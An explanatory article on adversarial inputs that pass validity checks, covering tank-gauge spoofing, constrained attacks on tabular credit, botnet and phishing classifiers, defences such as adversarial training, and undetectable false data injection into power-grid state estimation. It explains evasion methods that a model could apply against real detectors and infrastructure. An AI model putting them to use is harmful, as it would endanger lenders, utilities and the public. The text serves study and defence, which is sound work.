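# Adversarial inputs that stay within valid ranges, and the layered detection used against them

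## Valid inputs, validity checks and the attacks that pass them

Input validation means checking data before a program acts on it. A web server checks that an age is a number, a lender's website checks that the loan amount is one the lender offers, and an industrial controller checks that a pressure setting is one the valve can take. But an attacker who knows the permitted values can submit one that is false or harmful, and a program that checks only whether values are permitted will accept it. Researchers study this problem in machine learning, where a trained model sorts loan applicants, emails or network traffic, and in control engineering, where a controller runs a pump or part of a power grid.

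A *validity check* is a fixed rule applied to one input, such as a type, format or range test. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, divides these rules into syntactic ones (the input is a number where the program expects a number) and semantic ones (the number is between 0 and 10, or the word is on a fixed list). The *legal set* is all the inputs that pass the validity checks. MDN advises programmers to specify what they allow and reject everything else, because an attacker will look for a value they forgot to forbid.

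Other bodies use "input validation" more broadly. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes agreement between related fields, business rules, and proof of the sender such as a cryptographic signature. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a security community's guidance on AI systems, also applies the term to detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. These tests fail in different ways, so the narrow sense is worth keeping. In that sense, a validity check needs only the input and a rule, without a second measurement, a history or a model of what is usual.

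### A tank gauge under attack

For example, a water tank might have a gauge whose valid readings run from 0 to 10 metres. A controller runs the inlet pump until the reported level reaches 9.5 metres, then stops it. The true level is 9 metres and rising. An attacker who has broken into the link between the gauge and the controller replaces the 9 with a 5. The 5 passes the range check, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows.

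Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, write the report that reaches the controller as ȳ = y + δ, where y is the real measurement and δ is what the attacker adds. Here y is 9 and δ is −4, so the controller receives 5. As the water rises to 9.1 and then 9.2, the attacker changes δ to −4.1 and then −4.2 to keep the report at 5. An attacker who can read the real measurement can cancel it completely and so fully control what the controller receives. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that static rules, such as an alarm above a set pressure, give almost no protection against such an attacker, who can push the real process out of bounds while reporting a state within them.

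A narrower range would not help. The engineer could cut the permitted band to 4–9.6 metres, but 5 would still be in it, because the tank's level is near 5 metres for much of the time it operates. Any range that lets the plant run normally will include values that are false at a given moment, and the attacker needs only one of them.

The 5 is a *constrained adversarial input*: an input that an attacker has chosen or altered to cause a wrong decision while staying in the legal set. The machine-learning literature states the same idea as a search problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) gives the version behind an attack called CaFA, in which the attacker starts from a genuine input x and looks for a change δ that meets three conditions:

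- f(x + δ) ≠ y, so that the model f no longer gives the right answer y (which here stands for the answer, not for a measurement);
- x + δ ⊨ T, so that the changed input satisfies every rule in the set T;
- Cost(δ) ≤ ε, so that the change stays within the attacker's budget ε.

Without the middle condition, this is the ordinary adversarial example from work on images. The condition is nearly trivial for images, because a pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness and the attacker can clip any value outside that range. It is harder to meet for records in a table, where one column may hold whole numbers and another categories, each with its own range. T may also contain *relational constraints*, which are rules that link two or more fields.

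Keeping records valid does not seem to take the attacker much extra computing time. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) compared standard attack methods with versions that include an extra step to keep each record within the logic of the table. For example, a record can hold only one value in a category field, so an applicant cannot be part renter and part owner. The extra step added little to the total running time. A validity check will therefore stop an attacker who borrows an image attack without adapting it, but will probably only briefly delay one who adapts it.

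### Valid, true, normal and safe to act on

Data can pass validation and still be wrong, though people often assume otherwise. An input is *valid* if it obeys the rules, *true* if it matches the world, *normal* if it resembles past inputs, and *safe to act on* if the decision that follows does no harm. None of these four properties guarantees another, as a few days at the same tank can show.

| Report and situation | Valid | True | Normal | Safe to act on |
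|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 5; the level is 9 and rising, and an attacker has changed the report | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reports 5; the gauge has drifted and the level is 4.8 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reports 5; the level is 5, but a repair crew has opened a hatch at 6 metres | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reports 9.8 in the worst storm on record; the level is 9.8 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reports −1 for one second at every nightly restart; the tank is half full | no | no | yes | yes |
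| Reports 10.3; the tank has overfilled and the level is 10.3 | no | yes | no | yes |

In the last row, the check itself causes the harm. If the controller acted on the 10.3 reading, it would correctly stop the pump, but a rule that rejects the reading as impossible discards the one report that mattered.

The row with the repair crew involves no attacker and no false data. The controller lacks a fact that would have changed the decision, and no test of the level reading could supply it. Data can also become false without anyone tampering with it. For example, a customer's old address is still well formed after the customer moves.

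The first row is the worst case for a defender because the report is both valid and normal. A 5 passes the range check, and it should also pass a detector that compares each report with past ones, at least when the detector looks at one reading at a time.

### Tampering with data, and choosing one's own

Unlike the attacker at the tank, who changes someone else's data, a loan applicant is the legitimate sender. Suppose a lender's form accepts any yearly income up to a million, a repayment term of three or five years, and one of a dozen loan purposes. An applicant who earns 30,000 types 48,000, and the form accepts it. Any range narrow enough to reject that figure would also reject some of the lender's other customers.

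An applicant can craft such an input without lying. Suppose another borrower's purchase fits both "home improvement" and "other". The borrower picks "home improvement" after reading online that it is approved more often, and asks for three years instead of five for the same reason. Every field is valid, true and normal. If the model then approves a loan it would otherwise have rightly refused, the input meets the definition of a constrained adversarial input just as the forged 5 does.

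The two positions allow different defences. When someone tampers with a gauge reading, a correct value existed beforehand, and the defender can try to recover it, say from a second gauge, or can detect the change with a signature on each message. A signature doesn't help against the loan applicant, who signs the false figure personally. The lender has to find evidence outside the form, such as a payslip or a tax record, and for some fields, such as what the money is really for, there may be none. An attacker who takes over the gauge itself, rather than the link behind it, is an intermediate case. A second instrument could still measure the true level, but the false readings now carry a genuine signature.

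The attackers also differ in their access. Hashemi and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and overwrite every sensor at every time step, which in a real plant takes a serious break-in. The loan applicant needs just a web browser but controls only some of the record, since the repayment history comes from a credit bureau. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic literature review, found that 33 of the 53 studies it covered considered mutability, meaning limits on which fields an attacker can change. The other 20 may therefore let attackers change fields that no applicant can, so their success rates are a poor guide to what a lender faces.

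Researchers test these attacks in lending, among other fields. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) includes loan processing in its test domains, and *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) runs four attack methods on a credit-scoring dataset with lower and upper bounds on its features. The attacks search within these bounds, which explicitly define the valid inputs.

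### What the checks catch, and what the guidance asks for

Validity checks are still worthwhile, because malformed data can do harm before anyone considers whether it is true. According to MITRE, unchecked input can cause a crash, exhaust memory, expose confidential files or let an attacker execute commands. MITRE advises assuming that all input is malicious and accepting only what strictly conforms to the specification. For example, a field for colours should reject "boat", even though it contains only letters. MDN is more reserved about the security benefit. It calls generic validation a useful first line of defence against attacks that hide commands in input, but says that the main defence has to be specific to each attack.

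Industry came to the subject later. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the small computer that opens valves and starts motors in a plant, and for a long time many PLCs had no network connection beyond their own control system. In the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Project*, Sarah Fluchs, a leader of a project to write security rules for PLC programmers, describes a common excuse for skipping validation, which is that inputs from a physical process can only fall within a certain range. She writes that this assumption "stops working" once one allows for malice, and that many inputs, such as timers and set points, are not sensor values.

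The project's list, PLC Security's *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), recommends range checks inside the PLC as well as on the operator's screen, because an attacker can bypass the screen by sending packets straight to the controller. In its example, a valve pressure must lie between 0 and 100, and the PLC replaces anything else with 0. Zero is presumably safe for that valve, but the same code copied to the tank gauge would turn the true reading of 10.3 into 0 and keep the pump running. The list does recommend a default that does not harm the process, or else the last correct value and a log entry.

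The list also shows that the width of the range matters. An alarm timer normally set to 1.3 seconds will accept a setting of five minutes unless someone has restricted it, and an alarm that waits five minutes might never sound. A counter that should stop a process at 10,000 might not stop it if an attacker starts the count at 11,000. Tight limits catch both, along with operators' mistakes, which may be more common.

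Two of the practices check more than whether a single value is in range. Practice 12, on physical plausibility, is to restrict operators to entries that are practical or physically possible, and to raise an alarm when an operation finishes much faster or slower than the machinery allows. Fluchs gives the example of a dam gate that needs a minute to open but reports that it has opened in five seconds. PLC Security cites the 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where the system accepted an entry thousands of times above what operators typically needed. A sensible limit would have refused the entry, whether it was an attack or an error. Practice 11 is to use instruments that let one measurement confirm another. For example, the change in a tank's volume should equal the flow that the pump's meter has recorded. PLC Security notes that this works only if the attacker has not manipulated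 all the sensors at once. The forged 5 would pass the limit on entries but fail the comparison with the flow meter.

OWASP's entry on evasion, the practice of crafting inputs that lead a model into error, separates this problem from traditional validation because the inputs are "syntactically and semantically valid". Its entry on anomalous input warns that "not all malicious input is anomalous". These practitioner warnings come with no measurements, but the examples of the tank and the loan form support both.

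### Text, where almost everything is legal

A gauge that reports to the nearest tenth of a metre over a 10-metre range has 101 valid values. A text field of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on a plain English keyboard, has about 10^198. A program can check a message's length and character encoding, but almost any further rule would also reject messages from honest writers. A colour field can reject MITRE's example of "boat" because the allowed colours can be listed, but no such list is possible for acceptable emails.

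The attacker therefore has more freedom. OWASP describes a sender who adds a word to a phishing email so that the filter no longer recognises it, while the message to the victim stays the same. In another example, someone changes a few words of an offensive post and gets it past a filter built on a large language model and onto a public forum. Like the loan applicant, both attackers are legitimate senders of their own text. Systems that take instructions in ordinary language are also exposed to prompt injection, which OWASP treats separately. In this attack, the text contains commands that the model may follow, and those commands are as valid as any other text.

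### False alarms, adaptive attackers and layers

Any defence that goes beyond a fixed rule has to judge how suspicious an input is, and it will sometimes flag genuine ones. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine inputs that a detector flags. Hashemi and colleagues model sensor noise as a random quantity with no upper limit, so genuine readings will occasionally cross any threshold and the rate cannot be zero. The engineer sets the threshold by deciding how often false alarms are acceptable. OWASP likewise recommends testing a detector on normal use first and choosing a threshold with an acceptable rate. At one reading per second, even a rate of one in a thousand means about 86 false alarms a day.

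An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. Adapting to a validity check takes almost no skill, because web forms often display their limits. Adapting to a cleverer detector takes more, but Hashemi and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of the plant and the detection procedure. They compare this to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake, since an operator who can accept the damage from so strong an attacker can accept it from weaker ones. Their results therefore describe a worst case and give little indication of how often anyone achieves it.

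A *layer* is one of several safeguards, and it uses evidence the others do not use or acts at a point where they do not. The range check on the tank is one layer, and a comparison with the flow meter would be another. Several layers may not do better than one. For example, an attacker who controls both instruments can make the two readings agree.

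## Rules that link fields, and how attacks are made to obey them

An attacker who controls two fields of a record can make them agree, as with the two instruments at the tank. Many records have fields that depend on each other, such as a loan's size and its monthly instalment, and a program can reject any record in which these are inconsistent. Such relational constraints shrink the legal set. Researchers have disagreed about whether they shrink it enough to protect a model, and most of that disagreement is about how well the attacks were built.

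### Four kinds of rule

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, devised a small formal language for the rules that a table of data has to obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a follow-up from 2024, sort the rules into four kinds:

- *boundaries*, the lower and upper limits of a field;
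- *types*, meaning that a field holds whole numbers, continuous values or categories;
- *immutability*, meaning that the attacker cannot change a field;
- *feature relationships*, which are the relational constraints.

Ordinary validity checks cover boundaries and types. Immutability differs from the other constraints on the list because it restricts what the attacker may change, rather than what a finished record may contain. A defender who sees only the finished record cannot test immutability, or any other rule that refers to the original values, because the record doesn't include them. In one of the datasets below, the attacker may not reduce the number of network connections, but a record with 40 connections contains no evidence that there were originally 60.

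Both papers use a credit dataset built from the public loan records of Lending Club, an online lender. The model predicts whether a borrower will repay. Simonetto and colleagues identified 94 boundaries, 19 immutable fields and 10 relational constraints. They took the boundaries from the lowest and highest values in the training data, so the largest loan on file is the upper limit for a legal loan amount. Their botnet dataset, CTU-13, summarises traffic on a Czech university's network in 756 fields, with 360 relational constraints. A third dataset, of phishing links, has 14 relational constraints, including that a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it. The 2024 paper adds a dataset of intensive care records with 30 relational constraints.

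### A real object behind the numbers

A record can satisfy every written rule and still describe something that could not exist. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) give a stricter test, calling a record feasible if some set of raw data would produce every number in it through the usual summary operations, such as minimum, maximum and total.

Suppose a detector summarises a minute of traffic as two connections that carried 100 kilobytes in total, with 40 in the smaller and 70 in the larger. The average is 50, which lies between the minimum and the maximum as it should. But 40 and 70 add up to 110, so no traffic could have produced this record. A check that included only the rule about the average would still accept it.

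Researchers call actual files, packets and loans the *problem space*, and the table of numbers that describes them the *feature space*. An attacker who works in the problem space edits the malware file itself, so the result is always something that can exist. But Simonetto and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Pierazzi and colleagues, note that someone has to specify the permitted edits separately for each domain. Handling real objects also takes more computing than handling rows of numbers. Most of the attacks described here therefore work in the feature space, and their results are feasible only to the extent that the written rules are complete. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists this dependence among its limitations, because rules that contradict each other can lead to invalid results.

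### A loan whose instalment has to follow its amount

In the credit dataset, the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term in months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A customer who borrows 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month pays 332.14 a month. Suppose an attacker lowers only the amount, to 8,000, because the model approves smaller loans more readily. Both 8,000 and 332.14 are well within their ranges. But the repayment formula now gives an instalment of 265.71, so a program that compares the fields will find a gap of 66.43 and can reject the record. To avoid this, the attacker has to change the instalment as well. Extending the term to 60 months would change the required instalment again, to 177.96.

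On a real lender's website, the lender's software calculates the instalment from the amount, the rate and the term, so it always satisfies the rule. The rule therefore constrains an algorithm that edits rows of numbers, but not an applicant filling in the form. It would stop someone who has to supply the instalment as well as the other three figures, such as a broker who submits finished records, only if that person got the arithmetic wrong.

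### Moving linked fields together

An attack can keep a record valid by recalculating the dependent fields every time it changes one of them. Chernikova and Oprea sort dependent fields into families. At each step, their algorithm picks the field with the most influence on the model's answer. If that field belongs to a family, the algorithm changes one representative field first and then updates the others to match. If the record is then too far from the original, the algorithm halves the change and tries again.

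They tried this on a botnet detector that summarises each minute of traffic by port. The attacker could add traffic but not remove it, since that might break the botnet. When the algorithm raised the number of packets, it also adjusted the bytes and the duration, and kept each packet to at most 1,500 bytes. At the largest budget reported, the attack changed the verdict to benign for 99% of 397 malicious examples that the detector had caught. Above a moderate budget, it added at most 12 connections. A sample log entry shows 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, sent over about seven minutes.

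An infected machine could plausibly send such traffic to a server that the attacker owns, so these inputs are closer to feasible than most. However, the experiment used recorded traffic, not a live network. The drawback is that someone must write an update procedure for each family. Chernikova and Oprea describe their procedures as reusable and applied them to a second problem, detecting malicious domains, but Simonetto and colleagues considered the published code too closely tied to botnets for use elsewhere.

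### A price for every broken rule

A more general method starts from projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard attack on image classifiers. The attacker calculates how the model's error responds to a small change in each field, moves the fields in the direction that raises the error, pulls the record back if it exceeds the budget ε, and repeats. This requires full access to the model. When Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD on neural networks for the botnet and credit data, it fooled the botnet model every time and the credit model 22% of the time, but none of the resulting records obeyed all the rules. The researchers then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver that looked for a nearby valid record. Either the solver found none, or the model classified the corrected record correctly.

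Their next attempt, constrained PGD or C-PGD, builds the rules into the search itself. It turns each rule into a *penalty*, a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

- for an equality a = b, the penalty is |a − b|;
- for an inequality a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b).

The loan of 8,000 with an instalment of 332.14 has an equality penalty of 66.43. If the attack lowers the instalment to 300, the penalty falls to 34.29, so the algorithm can use the penalty to find the right direction. An example of an inequality is the rule that a customer's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A record with 12 open accounts and 9 total accounts has a penalty of 3, and one with 7 open accounts and 9 total accounts has a penalty of 0. Where a field may take either of two values, such as a term of 36 or 60 months, the penalty is the distance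 to the nearer value.

C-PGD then looks for the change δ that maximises

l(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ)

while the size of δ stays within ε. Here l measures how wrong the model h is about the true answer y, and the sum runs over all the rules ωᵢ. Some rules have penalties that the gradient cannot follow, and a separate repair step handles those.

C-PGD worked poorly. On the credit data, it obeyed the rules for 62% of the records it attacked and fooled the model for 22%, but it did both at once for just under 10%. On the botnet data, it never succeeded. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to that dataset's 360 rules, each of which adds a term to the sum and may pull the record in a different direction.

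*Constrained Adaptive Attack* introduces a better version, CAPGD. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and carries some momentum from one step to the next. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After each step, it repairs simple equations by replacing the field on the left with the value of the formula on the right. For the loan, it would change the amount to 8,000 and then set the instalment to 265.71.

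Simonetto and colleagues measure the effect as *robust accuracy*, the share of cases that the model still gets right after the attacker tries to change each one. They count only cases that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing links and bad loans, and they treat a result that breaks a rule as a failed attack. One credit model, a type of neural network called RLN, had an accuracy of 68.3% both before any attack and after ten steps of C-PGD. Ten steps of CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%. The repair step mattered only on the credit data. Without it, the robust accuracy of another credit model, TabNet, would have been 30.4% instead of 6.3%.

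CAPGD still failed on every botnet model. The botnet data include an equation in which two sums, with 90 fields between them, must both equal the total number of packets sent. The repair step has nothing to overwrite, because neither side is a single field. When Simonetto and colleagues removed every relational constraint except this equation, CAPGD still never succeeded.

### Attacks that search by trial and selection

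The 2021 paper's second attack, MoEvA2, uses an evolutionary search instead of following gradients. It begins with a population of identical copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules. In each generation, it mixes pairs of records and alters some fields at random. It then scores every record on how strongly the model still classifies it as suspicious, how far it is from the original, and its total penalty for breaking the rules. It keeps the records with the best trade-offs among these three scores for the next generation.

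MoEvA2 needs the model's probability score but not access to its inner workings, so it can also be used against random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to follow. Against neural networks, it succeeded on 97% of the credit records and all of the botnet records, compared with 10% and 0% for C-PGD under the same rules, models and budget ε.

Evolutionary search is slow, however, so the combined attack, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs CAPGD first and uses evolutionary search only on the records where CAPGD fails. For one credit model, this cut the running time from 50 seconds to 10. CAA also succeeds on more records than either method alone, because each method succeeds on some records where the other fails.

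### Whether the rules protect a model

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues make the best case for the rules as a defence in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021). They learned the rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form about the fields, then removes any rule that a recorded example breaks. One remaining rule might be that UDP traffic never carries TCP flags. The method produced 5,330 rules for a network intrusion dataset and 1,995 for a phishing dataset.

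Up to 82% of the examples PGD produced broke at least one of these rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then adjusted the invalid examples to obey the rules, changing up to a fifth of the fields. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy, because many of the adjusted examples no longer fooled it. They concluded that constrained domains are naturally harder to attack than images.

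The 34% figure is less reliable than it looks because an example that still broke a rule after the adjustment counted as correctly classified. On the phishing data, about 40% of PGD's examples could not be fixed. Counting them this way is fair only if the defender checks every record against the rules and rejects those that fail. That check would also reject some unaltered records, since 1.7% of those in the intrusion test data and 0.45% in the phishing test data broke learned rules. On a busy network, a rate of 1.7% would mean a great many false alarms. A record may break a learned rule simply because nobody has recorded its combination of values before.

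The 82% figure reflects PGD more than the domain, because PGD tends to change many fields slightly, and each change could break a rule. Sheatsley and colleagues also built an attack that changes one influential field at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples were invalid, and the researchers could fix almost all of those. For PGD, nearly 60% were invalid.

A year earlier, the same group had reached the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020). They attacked intrusion detectors with a method that changes few fields and follows the rules throughout. More than 95% of the attacks succeeded, and in one run they changed about four fields on average. The researchers then limited the attacker to a randomly chosen subset of the 41 fields in one dataset. The success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled fewer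 than about 12 fields, but it was still slightly under 50% with five.

That last test used only 317 attacks, chosen because the model was most confident about them. Such attacks should be harder to disguise than ordinary traffic, so the result may understate the danger. But the five fields were chosen at random, and the five a real attacker could change might be less useful. The traffic also dates from 1999. The result shows that a few free fields can be enough to disguise an attack, but it is a poor guide to how often they would be enough on a modern network.

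Later work mostly supports the 2020 view. The table gives the accuracy Simonetto and colleagues measured before and after CAA for five kinds of neural network designed for tabular data.

| Data (relational constraints) | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links (14) | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| Credit (10) | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
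| Botnets (360) | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.1 → 0.0 |
| Intensive care (30) | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

Dividing each drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy gives the attack's success rate on the cases the model had got right. This rate ranges from 38% to 90% for phishing links, 19% to 100% for credit, 0% to 100% for botnets and 18% to 93% for intensive care. The choice of model matters a lot. On the credit data, all five models faced the same ten relational constraints, but one kept most of its accuracy while another lost all of it.

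The many botnet rules protect against gradient attacks. When Simonetto and colleagues kept only a tenth of the largest group of these rules, CAPGD cut TabNet's accuracy to 43%. Accuracy was 84.5% with half of the group and 95.3% with all of it. But the evolutionary search cut the same model's accuracy to zero with every rule in force.

Some of the remaining resistance came from stopping the search early. On the botnet data, RLN's accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, 24.1% after 200, and zero after 1,000. VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0.2% between 100 and 1,000 generations. TabTransformer and STG, however, were still about 95% accurate after 1,000 generations. They may rely on fields that the attacker cannot change, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

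Lenders often use models built from decision trees, and these are vulnerable too. On the credit data, CAA reduced the accuracy of a random forest from 64.3% to 22.3%, and that of XGBoost, another popular tree method, from 68.3% to 9.1%. The attacker might not need the lender's model, because records that caused errors in the neural networks also caused errors in the tree models. The most effective set of these records reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 9.4%.

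These results are from 2024 or earlier, and attackers have at least as much reason to follow the rules now. A defender should therefore assume that an adaptive attacker will satisfy any rule that links only fields the attacker controls. A rule is more useful when one of its fields comes from another source, such as a credit bureau, or when a physical law links a reading to others that the attacker cannot reach.

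### Training the model on attacks

If the rules do not stop the attack, the defender can try to strengthen the model. In *adversarial training*, the defender generates attacks against the model, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. Simonetto and colleagues did this with PGD examples and then ran CAA again. The table shows robust accuracy without and with this training.

| Data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
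|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 8.9 → 56.7 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 |
| Credit | 7.9 → 70.3 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Botnets | 95.3 → 95.3 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Intensive care | 45.9 → 65.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

Some of these gains are large. On the credit data, TabTransformer's accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 70.3%, and its accuracy without an attack rose slightly. But the training greatly reduced other models' accuracy without an attack. On the same data, TabNet's fell from 67.4% to 0.0%, so it classified every bad loan as good, and STG's fell from 66.4% to 15.6%.

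Too many false alarms would be harder to notice, because these figures cover only the cases that an attacker would want to disguise. A model that rejected every loan applicant would score 100% with or without an attack. A few of the best results look suspicious for this reason. When Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with artificially generated records, three of the five intensive-care models reached a robust accuracy of exactly 100.0%. They may have been that good, but a model that predicted death for every patient would get the same score. Telling the two apart would require the false-alarm rate, which robust accuracy on one class does not include.

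The results can also depend on how long the attacker searches. Without adversarial training, RLN looked safe on the botnet data until the attacker ran more generations. Its 97.1% after adversarial training might hold up better, but the experiment with longer searches covered only the model without that training. Adversarial training also prepares a model mainly for the kinds of attack used in training. In the 2021 paper, training on C-PGD's examples reduced MoEvA2's success on the credit data only from 97% to 95%, whereas training on MoEvA2's own examples reduced it to 85%.

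### Adding rules on purpose

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to make the record harder to forge by adding rules that the domain did not have. Their method, *constraint augmentation*, creates a new field from two important fields that the attacker can change. The new field is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 50,000. A loan of 10,000 to someone earning 60,000 gives a 1. If the attacker lowers the income to 45,000, both are below average, and the new field has to become 0. The defender trains the model on the original and new fields. The researchers chose a field that jumps between 0 and 1 because an attacker can't use gradients to work out how to change it.

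All the figures are attack success rates for MoEvA2, so lower is better for the defender. Subtracting a figure from 100 gives the percentage of attacked decisions that did not change, which is close to robust accuracy but leaves out cases the model got wrong before the attack.

| Model and data | No defence | Adversarial training | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, credit | 97.5 | 82.0 | 80.4 | about 77 |
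| Neural network, botnets | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Random forest, credit | 41.5 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Random forest, botnets | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Random forest, malware | 39.3 | 37.7 | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| Random forest, phishing links | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 15.9 |

On the credit data, the share of the neural network's decisions that held under attack rose from 2.5% to just under 20% with the added constraints, and to about 23% with both defences, which is still too low for a lender to rely on. For the random forest on the same data, over 99% held with both defences. The added fields left ordinary performance about the same, unlike some of the adversarial training in the 2024 paper.

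The fall from 100% to zero on the botnet data is the most striking result and perhaps the least certain. MoEvA2 ran for 1,000 generations on that data. Against the undefended model, it succeeded on only 13% of cases after 100 generations and on nearly all after 500, so the zero may mean that the search needed more than 1,000 generations against the defended model.

Simonetto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the added rules, but MoEvA2 has to find the right value of each new field by trial and selection. The experiment does not seem to have tested an attacker who calculates that value from the two original fields, much as CAPGD's repair step recalculates the instalment. In practice the defender's own software would probably do the calculation, so the attacker could ignore the new field. The added rule would then not stop any attacker, and any remaining protection would have to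 come from what the model had learned by training on the extra fields.

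## Checking measurements against each other

Physical laws supply many relational constraints between readings from separate meters, and an attacker may not control every meter. Power that flows into a junction of the grid must flow out, and the flow along a line depends on the voltages at both ends, so a false reading from one meter should disagree with accurate readings from others. An operator can check for disagreement by predicting each reading from the available evidence and calculating the *residual*, the difference between the reported and predicted values.

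### Estimating the state of a power grid

The operator of a power grid needs to know the voltage at every *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Each voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle, and the full list of these numbers is the *state* of the grid. Many meters report other quantities, such as the power flowing along a line, so the control centre has to calculate the state from the readings, which is called *state estimation*. Later decisions, such as how much each power station should generate, depend on the result.

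Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, start from the usual linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state values, and e is meter noise. H is a table of numbers that depends on how the lines connect and their electrical properties. Engineers call this the DC model because its equations resemble those for direct current, although the grid carries alternating current.

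A grid normally has more readings than unknowns, and because of the noise no state fits them all exactly. The control centre therefore picks the state with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors:

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

R contains the noise variance σᵢ² of each meter, so accurate meters count for more. The residuals are r = z − Hx̂, and *bad-data detection* combines them into one score:

J = Σ rᵢ² / σᵢ²

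If the noise follows a bell curve and every meter works, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator sets the alarm at a value that J exceeds, say, 5% of the time when the readings are genuine. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) simulate a 14-bus grid with 68 readings and 27 unknowns, which gives 41 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 56.94.

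The test works well against broken or badly calibrated meters, whose errors are rarely coordinated. In a *false data injection* attack, someone alters the readings to corrupt the estimate and can coordinate the changes.

### Three meters

Suppose three meters measure one unknown quantity x, where two should read x and the third should read 2x. The true value of x is 10, every meter accepts readings from 0 to 50, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The least-squares estimate of x is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. Three readings and one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, so the 5% threshold for J is 5.99. The table leaves out the noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

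| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 20 (genuine) | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 13, 10, 20 | 10.5 | 2.5, −0.5, −1 | 7.5 | yes |
| 13, 13, 20 | 11 | 2, 2, −2 | 12 | yes |
| 13, 13, 26 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |

A range check would accept all four rows. The comparison catches an attacker who forges one meter or the first two, but not an attacker who forges all three consistently.

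The comparison can miss a small forgery, but it still limits the damage. An attacker who controls only the first meter can raise its reading by about 2.7 before J reaches the threshold, which moves the estimate by 0.45. With only the range check, the same attacker could report 50 and move the estimate by 6.7.

The attack in the third row sets off the alarm but can still succeed. Operators often look for the faulty meter by dividing each residual by its expected spread and suspecting the meter with the largest result. For the readings 13, 13 and 20, this gives 2.2 for each forged meter and 3.5 for the untampered one. An operator who discards the untampered meter and estimates again gets 13, with no residual.

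### Why a consistent forgery passes

The last row is an example of a general attack that Liu, Ning and Reiter published in 2009. The attacker chooses any false change c to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residuals are

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which are the old ones. In the example, c is 3 and a is (3, 3, 6).

Meter noise doesn't make the attack easier to detect. If the genuine readings are 11, 9.5 and 20, the estimate is 10.08 and J is 1.21. If the attacker adds (3, 3, 6), the readings become 14, 12.5 and 26, and the estimate rises to 13.08, but J is still 1.21. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, confirmed this on a simulated 14-bus grid, where the attack changed the residual by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

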